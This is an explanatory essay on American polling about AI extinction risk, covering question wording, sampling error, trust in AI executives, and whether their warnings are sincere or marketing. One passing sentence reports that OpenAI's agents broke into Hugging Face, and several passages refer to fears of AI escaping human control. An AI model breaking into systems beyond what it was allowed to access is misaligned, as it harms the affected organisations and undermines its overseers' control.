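The Argument's and Yahoo/YouGov's results both use the word "likely", yet The Argument's figure is about half of Yahoo/YouGov's. The Argument's decision to poll only registered voters doesn't explain the gap, because the Yahoo/YouGov figure was 53% among both registered voters and all adults. Timing probably doesn't explain it either, because The Argument's poll was the later of the two, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows Americans growing more worried about AI over the years.

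This may be partly because "destroy humanity" is vaguer than "go extinct". Someone who expects AI to ruin human relationships or make people useless might agree that it will destroy humanity, even if they don't expect anyone to die.

The choice of answers may matter as much. Yahoo/YouGov reported only "likely" and "unlikely" answers to this question, and they add up to 100%. When the same people could answer "not sure" about whether AI would be good or bad for humanity, 13% did. If 13% had also said "not sure" about the destruction of humanity, and had come equally from both sides, the "likely" share would have fallen from 53% to about 46%, less than a majority.

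The order of the answers can affect results too, since people tend to favour the options they see first on a screen or hear last on the phone. Pollsters can cancel this out by reversing the order for half the sample, as AP-NORC did in *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey on other subjects.

Pollsters can also measure the effect of wording by giving two versions of a question to randomly chosen halves of the sample. Yahoo/YouGov did this in the same survey with a question about the demolition of the East Wing of the White House. Half the respondents read a neutral version, and the other half read one that included Donald Trump's praise for the project. Disapproval was 57% with the neutral wording and 59% with the praise, so wording doesn't always matter. The same test with "will destroy" and "could potentially threaten" would show how much of the gap between the AI polls comes from their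 wording.

Fewer people single out AI when they are asked to compare it with other dangers. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Only 16% picked robots or AI, against 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for a pandemic and 22% for a meteor or asteroid. Another 3% picked a zombie apocalypse, which suggests that some people don't answer polls seriously. The 16% figure is compatible with 53% thinking two months later that AI would probably destroy humanity, because a person can consider AI dangerous and still think three other things are more dangerous.

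### Samples and margins of error

The pollsters chose their samples in different ways. YouGov selects people from an opt-in panel, whose members have signed up to take surveys online, so it misses people who would never join one. It then weights the answers, counting some people more than others, so that the sample matches the population on age, sex, race, education, past vote and a few other characteristics. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had interviewers dial random landline and mobile numbers for a survey that July, a method that misses people who don't answer calls from strangers.

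A poll's margin of error covers only chance differences in who ends up in the sample. Yahoo/YouGov reports a margin of 3.1 percentage points, so its 53% is consistent with a true figure of about 50% to 56%, which barely establishes a majority. A margin of that size is far too small to explain the 46-point gap between The Argument's result and Quinnipiac's.

Margins of error from different pollsters aren't always comparable. For a simple random sample, the usual margin in percentage points is at most 98 divided by the square root of the number of people. That gives 2.3 points for Yahoo/YouGov's 1,770 respondents. The published margin is larger, presumably because weighting makes a result less precise and YouGov adjusts for that. Politico's published margin is 2.2 points, which is what the simple formula gives for 2,064 people, so it probably leaves out the adjustment and makes the poll look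 more precise than it is.

### Why so few people call it a top issue

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought humanity would probably go extinct because of AI, but only about 2% of voters thought so and also listed AI as one of their top two issues. The other 25% did not list it. In total, 6% of voters listed AI, so roughly two-thirds of them must have had some reason other than thinking extinction was likely.

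One explanation is that many people don't hold the belief very firmly. SmarterArticles (2026) argues in *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* that if people held it as a real conviction, there would be boycotts, huge petitions and a bloc of single-issue voters.

The Yahoo/YouGov tables contain better evidence for this. In that poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. Those figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have said that both were likely, which is hard to make sense of. And 53% thought AI would probably destroy humanity, but only 47% thought its effect on humanity would be mostly negative, so some people apparently expected AI to destroy humanity but didn't say that its effect would be mostly negative. These answers suggest that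 people were reacting to each statement as it came up, not reporting a view they had already worked out.

Some people may already expect the world to end. In an older YouGov poll, 51% said humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years, and 18% said the same about the next ten years. These people might agree that almost any frightening technology will destroy humanity.

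Another explanation is that people have more pressing worries, and can believe in a distant catastrophe while still voting on food prices. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 71% of American respondents were concerned about affording groceries, and 60% felt more anxious about money than a year earlier.

Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's results, think the danger will stay theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. Jain compared it to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights across the United States, would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court had done it. Jain sees a hint of the same thing in the AI poll, where voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

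People might also feel powerless. If neither party seems able to prevent an AI disaster, even frightened voters have no reason to choose between them on that issue. According to Fortune, the AP-NORC poll found little confidence in either party's ability to manage AI, which fits this explanation. But it's still a guess, because the pollsters didn't ask people why they had left AI off their lists.

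The question must account for some of the gap, because when people can name only two issues, one that everybody ranks third scores zero. SmarterArticles makes too much of a similar result, the absence of AI from the 16 national worries in a March 2026 Gallup survey. If Gallup didn't offer AI as an option, its absence can't show that people weren't worried about it.

The Argument's headline phrase, "Don't care", is therefore too strong. Pressing worries and the two-issue limit would keep AI low on the list even if every respondent had meant what they said about extinction. The inconsistent answers suggest that some of them hadn't thought about it much. The 6% may also be out of date, because The Argument finished polling a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and three months before Coxon resigned.

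Surveys would help separate the explanations if they asked people for a percentage, then for their reasons, and also asked what they would give up to reduce the risk. The Quinnipiac University Poll came close to that last question when it asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 86% said yes. But few of those respondents would expect to give up anything themselves because of the delay.

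### What people fear more than autonomous AI

More Americans worry about people using AI to do harm than about AI doing harm by itself. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% said there would be no harm.

A terrorist who used AI to design a virus could threaten human survival, so many of the people in Quinnipiac's 73% may have been thinking of terrorists rather than machines that escape control. Coxon and Hubinger were warning mainly about such machines. The public's worry is closer to the broad category behind Amodei's 10% to 25%, which included people misusing AI.

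More people worry about ordinary harms than about extinction. The fairest comparison is a YouGov survey about technology in general, because it asked about each harm in the same way. It found that 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Among people who had worked in the technology industry, that last figure was 43%.

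Jobs come up in nearly every poll about AI. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In a Fox News poll the next month, 56% of voters said AI hurts job creation and 63% said it hurts privacy (Balara, 2026). These numbers measure how many people expect a harm, not how bad they think it would be. Someone who is certain that AI will eliminate jobs, and thinks it probably won't kill everyone, could still consider extinction the greater danger.

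### Democrats, Republicans and other countries

Neither party has consistently been more worried. In October 2025, 57% of Republicans and 48% of Democrats told Yahoo/YouGov that AI would probably destroy humanity, with 27% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats calling it very likely. In Politico's September 2026 poll, however, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters.

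These two polls can't establish that the parties swapped places, because the questions and the groups were different. YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives are more useful because they cover the same groups and the same worry in both years. Between 2023 and 2026, the share concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and slipped from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

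A 17-point gap is large, but much smaller than the one on climate change. In YouGov's 2025 survey of likely causes of extinction, 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans picked climate change, while 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans picked AI. The limit of three picks may have lowered the Democrats' figure for AI, since most of them used one on climate change. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies how people reason, asked about 16 worries related to AI and found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. Its statistical model based on demographic characteristics explained only 8% of the variation between people.

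The differences by gender and age in the Yahoo/YouGov poll were as big as the one between the parties. 58% of women expected AI to destroy humanity, compared with 48% of men. Nearly 60% of people aged 30 to 64 expected it, compared with about 46% of those younger or older. The margin of error for each of these groups is much wider than 3.1 points, so a difference of only a few points between them could easily be due to chance.

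All of these figures are American, so they can't be applied to the rest of the world. SmarterArticles notes that surveys in Britain have repeatedly found majorities for strict limits on superhuman AI, but someone can want limits without expecting extinction. To compare countries, pollsters would have to ask the same question, with the same answer choices, at about the same time, because a change in wording could easily look like a national difference.

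## Do people trust the executives who give the warnings?

Most Americans don't trust the people who run AI companies, but many think those people are sincere when they say AI could kill everyone. In September 2026, about half of Americans thought the leaders giving such warnings believed them. In another poll that month, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When pollsters ask who should make the rules for AI, people usually prefer governments and scientific bodies to the companies.

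A person can think an executive is sincere and still not trust him, though news reports often treat the two as one opinion. Suppose a bus driver says his brakes may be failing and keeps driving. His passengers might be sure he means it and think he is being reckless. Or they might think he is a careful driver and still want a mechanic to decide whether the bus is safe.

A poll asked young adults which executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. TechSpot mixed up two of these judgements when it described the people who trusted Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as believing in his "intentions for AI". Someone with good intentions can still act irresponsibly, for example because competitors are catching up. Jacob Coxon's complaint about Anthropic was similar.

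### Do people think the warnings are sincere?

The best evidence is Public First's September 2026 poll for Politico. According to The Express Tribune, about half of respondents said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% said the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described this second view more harshly, as calling the warnings a "marketing stunt".

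Neither article gives the exact question or says how the remaining quarter of respondents answered, though some were probably unsure. People who considered the leaders sincere outnumbered those who saw the warnings as marketing by about two to one, but may not have been a majority.

The two answers are also compatible, since an executive could be frightened of AI and know that saying so makes his product sound impressive. Unless the poll offered another option, anyone who thought this had to pick whichever answer seemed closer.

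The timing may have raised the result, because Public First started interviewing the day after Amodei's essay came out and less than a week after Coxon resigned. A single poll can't show whether people would have said the same in the spring.

Landymore cited the 48% who wanted to pause AI development as evidence that the public was "buying what AI leaders are saying". But people can want a pause because they are worried about their jobs, and they can fear AI without believing its makers. In the same poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, so at least 13% saw such a risk but did not say that the leaders believed their own warnings.

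### Do people expect the executives to act responsibly?

In a Quinnipiac University Poll about the leaders of AI companies in general, only 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in them and 21% had some, while 29% had "not so much" and 45% had none. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The gap between those with at least some trust and those with little or none is too large to be due to chance.

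It is less clear what people did not trust the leaders to do. Someone who blames data centres for her electricity bill could answer "none at all" without having thought about extinction. The question also covered all AI company leaders, including some, such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who think talk of extinction does harm.

In a poll published in August 2026, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*). Most respondents distrusted all nine executives on the list. The figures below come from TechSpot, Wilkins and TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*.

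| Executive | Company | Trust | Don't trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35% | 65% |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31% | 69% |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX | 30% | 70% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29% | 71% |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | 26% to 29% | about 70% |
| Sundar Pichai | Alphabet (Google) | 26% | 75% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24% | 75% |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | 21% | 79% |
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 19% | 81% |

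(TechSpot ranks Huang between Zuckerberg and Pichai without giving his exact figure.)

Wilkins's headline describes distrust as hatred, and the article calls the results "approval ratings", but the poll measured neither hatred nor approval. A person can like an executive, or use his products every day, and still not trust him to act responsibly on AI.

For each executive with exact figures, the two shares add up to between 99% and 101%, so the poll apparently didn't let people say they didn't know. This probably hurt Amodei most. In April 2026, Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) reported that 50% of adults weren't familiar with him and another 24% had no view either way, while 12% had a favourable opinion and 13% an unfavourable one. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reported that Altman was better known, with 31% unfamiliar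 with him, but that opinion of him was more negative on balance, at 18% favourable and 28% unfavourable.

Among people in the Verasight survey who had an opinion, nearly half viewed Amodei favourably, compared with about 39% for Altman. Yet Amodei did seven points worse than Altman in the CNBC poll. The most likely reason is that the CNBC poll's only answers were "trust" and "don't trust", and people who have never heard of an executive won't say they trust him. The comparison is rough, because Verasight surveyed adults of all ages and asked about favourability, not trust. But Anthropic itself had a good reputation that spring, and Axios (2026) reported that it ranked 15th among the 100 highly visible companies in the Axios Harris poll.

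Some people see a big difference between the companies. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) asked about AI in war after the US Department of War had blacklisted Anthropic and signed a deal with OpenAI. A 27-year-old man in Ohio answered, "OpenAI are traitors to humanity and Anthropic should get a medal." He was judging the companies' actions on weapons rather than their leaders' warnings of extinction.

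The CNBC results don't suggest that warning about extinction makes an executive more or less trusted. Musk has given such warnings since 2014 and Zuckerberg has called them irresponsible, but their scores were one point apart, well within the margin of error. This is a weak test, since the two men differ in many other ways. The poll also came out a month before Amodei called for slower development, so it can't show how that affected his reputation.

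Older people would probably have given the nine executives somewhat better scores. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly had fallen from 30% to 20% in a year, compared with a fall from 31% to 27% among all adults. However, Gallup asked about any business that uses AI, not just the companies that build it.

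Trust also varies by party. Republicans were the most trusting group in Gallup's survey, at 35%, down from 41% a year earlier. In the Axios Harris poll, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026.

In a social media post that August, quoted by Common Dreams (2026), Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that went back decades. He wrote that ordinary people always suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He didn't think a publicity campaign would help, but thought "actually curing cancer" might. If he is right, most of the distrust predates the warnings, and neither frightening nor reassuring statements will change it much.

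### Who should set the rules?

Two months after the one-sentence extinction statement in 2023, 82% of the 1,001 Americans in a YouGov poll said they didn't trust tech executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). In the same poll, 56% of voters supported a federal agency to regulate it and 14% didn't.

Later polls have compared the companies with specific alternatives. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group with an interest in the result, reported that international scientific organisations came first when the firm asked who should determine the course of advanced AI, with national government agencies a very close second. About half of the respondents favoured scientific organisations of some kind.

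In the same survey, 69% of respondents named AI researchers at universities and non-profits, and international bodies, among the sources they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. People may therefore give more weight to a warning from Geoffrey Hinton than to the same warning from Altman.

In the CNBC poll, 76% of the young adults also wanted someone outside the companies to make the rules, with 40% choosing the federal government and 36% an independent expert body. Another 8% wanted no regulation. Lahiri wrote in *AI has failed to win people's trust* that "only 36%" chose the expert body, which makes it sound as though few people wanted independent oversight, but that figure leaves out those who chose the government.

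In a quite different result, a 2025 Gallup survey found that 54% of Americans thought the government should write the rules for companies developing AI, and that a similar share thought the companies should work together on a shared set. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so some people must have agreed with both. They may want companies to contribute without having the last word. The advocacy group Public Citizen, whose figures match this survey's, reports that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI products for safety.

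The AP-NORC poll in Fortune showed that the companies' unpopularity doesn't make politicians popular. In *Artificial Intelligence: Topline Report* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 68% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% thought it had done too much. Asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and a third weren't sure.

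The British public has similarly mixed views. TechRound reports that 89% of people polled by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, supported an independent AI regulator with the power to enforce its decisions. In the same research, 84% feared that the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest.

On 29 September, the day before Quinnipiac released its results, President Trump announced that AI companies would police themselves. Claims Journal reports that executives agreed over lunch at the White House to voluntary measures, including safety assessments by third parties, in place of new federal rules. Quinnipiac had finished interviewing two days earlier, so its figures aren't a reaction to the deal. They suggest the deal was only partly what people wanted, because most supported independent standards that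 were compulsory, not voluntary.

That support might shrink if stricter rules seemed likely to help China. In the same poll, 69% agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China in AI, and Claims Journal points out that it is unclear whether people would put that or stricter rules first.

People can also want AI regulated without accepting the warnings. Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 77% of registered voters considered federal action on AI rules extremely or very urgent. But when the research firm Engagious tested political messages about AI, it found that people supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks (*AI message testing August 2026*, 2026).

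### How can people believe someone they don't trust?

People can believe someone they distrust if he seems to have nothing to gain from what he says. They expect the head of an AI company to say that its products are safe, so they learn little when he does. A warning from him that the technology could kill everyone is more surprising, because it might scare off customers and bring in regulators.

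American courts reason similarly. They usually exclude second-hand statements but admit some that were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) tested the idea in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*. A criminal who argued for weaker law enforcement persuaded few people, but when he argued for tougher enforcement, against his own interest, he was about as persuasive as a prosecutor.

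An invented example shows how this could work with AI. A listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous. She assumes that 20% of executives would warn the public if it is, and that 5% would if it isn't. In both cases, she assumes the rest would say that everything was fine.

1. She hears an executive give a warning. By her own assumptions, this is four times as likely if AI is dangerous, so her 10% rises to about 31%.
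2. If he had reassured her instead, she would have learned very little, because most executives would do that in either case. Her 10% would have fallen to about 9%.
3. Now suppose she decides that warnings help to sell AI, and that 20% of executives would give one whether or not there was any danger. The warning then tells her nothing, and she stays at 10%.

She never has to ask whether the executive behaves responsibly. She only has to ask whether he would have said the same thing if AI were safe. (She also has to assume that he knows what he is talking about, since a sincere person can be wrong.)

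The 26% who told Politico's pollsters that the warnings were marketing fit step 3. They don't see the warnings as statements against interest, so this explanation can't apply to everyone. But they don't necessarily think AI is harmless. They may ignore what executives say about it and rely on other evidence.

Reassurance from a distrusted person can backfire. In August 2026 Zuckerberg published a long essay promising "personal superintelligence for everyone". Russell Brandom, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, responded, "the fact that Zuckerberg isn't worried makes me more worried," as quoted by Common Dreams. Brandom was discussing what AI might do to society, including replacing lawyers, rather than extinction.

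The warning can also make people who believe it distrust the executive who gives it. An executive who says his technology might kill everyone, and keeps building it, is admitting that he is taking that risk with other people's lives. Coxon said many at Anthropic reply that someone less careful would otherwise build it first. A listener who doesn't accept that reply may believe the executive is completely sincere and trust him less because of it.

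The size of this effect is unknown, and warnings don't always persuade people. In its first round of tests, Engagious told people they should worry about catastrophic risks because others had issued warnings. It concluded that this did not make a plausible case.

### Do the same people hold both views?

The published results don't show how many of the people who think AI leaders are sincere also distrust them. That would take a cross-tabulation, a table showing how people who gave one answer responded to another question. But the results are enough to calculate a minimum.

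In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders. Those figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of the Americans polled shared the executives' concern to some extent but had little or no trust in them.

The same calculation for sincerity is less certain because it combines two polls. If about 50% of Americans think the warnings are sincere and 74% distrust AI company leaders, between 24% and 50% hold both views. However, Politico's pollsters asked only about leaders who give warnings, while Quinnipiac's asked about all AI company leaders, and some people may trust Amodei but distrust the rest.

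Party differences also suggest that trust in AI companies isn't the main reason people believe in the danger. Democrats have become more sceptical of the AI industry than Republicans, yet in Politico's poll Harris's voters saw more risk than Trump's that AI would destroy humanity. But Trump has played down the risk, and his voters may be following him rather than judging the executives for themselves.

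## Are the warnings sincere, or do they serve the companies?

The executives who warn of extinction probably mean it. Altman, Amodei and Musk discussed the danger before they had an AI product to sell, and Altman and Musk wrote to each other about it privately. But a sincere warning can help a company, so people who call the warnings marketing may be partly right.

Sceptics argue that the warnings advertise how powerful AI is, invite rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. They also argue that anyone who believed the warnings would stop building AI. Only this last argument is directly about what the executives believe. The others are mostly about effects, which a sincere warning could have too.

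### Does fear sell AI?

In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, says he thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". He argues that investors have bet so much on AI that they need it to be the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. If AI can do that, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar share offerings.

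Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Richard Seymour applies the term to Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), though he accepts that both men believe what they say.

Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* describes the CEOs' frightening message as effective for fundraising but scary for consumers. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, around the time an NBC News poll found that only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. Steve Dowling, who once ran OpenAI's public relations, told a panel that the gloomy talk was "part fundraising" and "probably a little part ego, too". But Axios doesn't identify any investor who was persuaded by a warning, and most of the remarks it collected were about jobs and social disruption, not extinction.

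Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the investment boom. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think there is a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the money, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risk.)

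Most heads of the largest technology companies don't use fear to sell AI, which suggests that it isn't a good way to do so. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Jensen Huang of Nvidia told *The New Yorker* that he had never worried about the technology, and his company's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out. But Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the one-sentence statement in 2023, and Sundar Pichai of Google has said that humanity could lose control of AI.

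Mark Zuckerberg apparently thought the warnings were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to dinner in 2014 and tried to talk him out of them, partly because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

This is good evidence against an industry-wide plot, but weaker evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon have huge businesses to protect, while a young AI company has to persuade investors to pay for models that don't exist yet, so fear could help Anthropic even if it hurt Microsoft. Quotations are also an imperfect guide to what executives think. AI Impacts, a research group that collects them, expects "strong selection bias" in both the people and the words that such collections include.

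Altman's record doesn't fit the simplest version of the marketing argument. In answer to a question in January 2023, he spoke of "lights-out for all of us". Asked a similar question at a Senate hearing that May, he didn't mention extinction, though he signed the statement about it two weeks later. In November he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* doesn't mention extinction, and that December he predicted that AGI would matter much less than most people expected. Amodei became more upbeat too. In November 2024 he said that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down", though less than two years later he asked everyone to slow down.

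Altman's warnings became milder as OpenAI had more to sell. A cynic could reply that fear is most useful early on, when a company needs idealistic recruits and donors, and becomes a nuisance once it has customers and regulators. OpenAI's early emails give this some support, as its promise to make AI safe evidently helped it hire. Musk wrote in December 2015 that the whole point of announcing OpenAI was "to attract top talent". Three days later, Altman told him that the new recruits were joking about the large counter-offers they expected from DeepMind, which didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

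Neither version explains very well why Altman and Amodei called for slower development in September 2026. Their companies had share offerings ahead, and fast growth is much of what investors in an AI company are paying for.

### Early statements and private emails

The strongest evidence of sincerity is from before the companies existed. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) links to a 62-page discussion from 27 October 2013 in which Amodei debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about superintelligence. Amodei didn't work in the technology industry at the time. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary OpenAI employee, he worried that companies would neglect safety in an arms race and hoped they could cooperate, which is close to what he proposed nine years later.

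Alexander also retells a story from *The New Yorker* about Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI companies to prevent a race. He recalls that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to the question "So how do we raise more money?" If Hedley remembers correctly, Brockman saw the proposal as a distraction from fundraising rather than a way to raise money.

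Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many private messages public. In the earliest email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, dated 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) shows that when Musk texted Altman in February 2023 that "the fate of civilization is at stake", Altman replied "i agree with that".

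Private messages are better evidence of sincerity than speeches because the writer isn't performing for the public. But Altman still had a reason to emphasize the danger when he wrote to Musk, because he knew Musk was afraid of AI and by October 2015 was asking him to commit $100 million. Musk's emails are less suspect because he was the one being asked for money.

The documents also show other motives. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* quotes an August 2017 note in which the writer, apparently Brockman, asks, "What will take me to $1B?" A year later, Altman told Musk that he wasn't "doing this for the money anyway" and didn't plan to take shares. In September 2017, his co-founders Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had asked Altman in an email, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

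Alexander argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. This makes it hard to believe that the companies invented the fear. But Alexander doesn't directly compare company researchers with academics, and a list of famous people who quit to campaign can't show what a typical researcher thinks. Alexander goes too far in calling the marketing story "clearly false", because evidence about what people believe can't refute Serazio's claim about the warnings' effects.

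### Rules that only large companies can afford

Yann LeCun has been one of the loudest proponents of the idea that AI companies spread fear in order to influence regulators. Economists call this regulatory capture: an industry gets rules that protect it from competition. Suppose a safety rule costs every AI company $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. (LeCun has an interest of his own, since he now runs an AI company that competes with the leaders.)

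*Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (Meyer, 2023) reported that Altman openly acknowledged at the Senate hearing the danger of rules that only companies as big as his could meet. In his first email to Musk about the project, he had promised to "aggressively support all regulation". A month later he proposed publishing a letter in favour of rules once the new laboratory was under way.

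If the companies were really after capture, they should have lobbied for strict rules. Mostly they did the opposite:

- In Europe, Altman said OpenAI might leave if the AI Act was too demanding, then quickly took it back. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, lobbied to keep models like the one behind ChatGPT out of the law.
- In November 2023 Altman said that current models were fine and that heavy regulation probably wasn't needed "for the next couple of generations".
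- In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety requirements, and the governor vetoed it. The bill was aimed mainly at models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the largest companies and left most start-ups alone.

The capture argument fits Anthropic better, since it helps fund a group that backs candidates who favour regulation. Under Amodei's 2026 plan, the leading companies would also agree on common standards and limits, and newcomers might fairly object to rules written by the companies already ahead. But limiting how fast the leaders can go would also help their rivals catch up, and a company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to want that.

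Some critics say that talk of extinction encourages regulation that suits the companies, while others say it weakens regulation. Both could be true if a company asks for rules on future models while resisting rules on the ones it sells now. Sam Altman's statements in 2023 fit that description, but he may also have sincerely believed that only future models would be dangerous.

### Does extinction draw attention away from present harms?

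When the one-sentence statement came out in May 2023, Fortune (2023) complained that it directed attention to long-term risks and away from propaganda and bias. A *Nature* editorial made the same complaint a few weeks later, saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) argues more broadly that the obsession with doomsday hides a deadlier problem, which is that American regulators no longer work.

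Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to individual readers. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

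Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, or how great their impact would be. If the distraction argument were right, people who had read about extinction would have given lower ratings to immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation.

| Experiment | Rating of immediate harms | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
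|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 2 | Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 2 | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Capability (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Impact (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing many hypotheses, some of which would look significant by chance. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

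Six of the seven changes are increases, so reading about extinction tended, if anything, to make people slightly more worried about immediate harms. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, was just short of statistical significance. It didn't reappear in the larger third experiment, but that experiment had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect in Britain. In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

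The paper's title slightly overstates its result, which was no consistent evidence of distraction. The participants read a few headlines once, and months of coverage might affect them differently. They could also rate every danger highly, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise says that the experiments count against a simple form of distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

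Researchers could test that by counting the hours lawmakers spent on bias, privacy and jobs before and after a surge of extinction coverage. Even a drop in those hours wouldn't show that the companies had planned it. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the executives signed the extinction statement alongside academics, politicians and campaigners, most of whom had no AI company to protect.

### If they believe it, why do they keep building?

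Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, questions the credibility of people who praise AI's potential and then warn of its dangers, and notes that some of them have invested heavily in AI companies. Many people share the intuition that someone who really thought a product had a 10% chance of killing everyone would stop making it.

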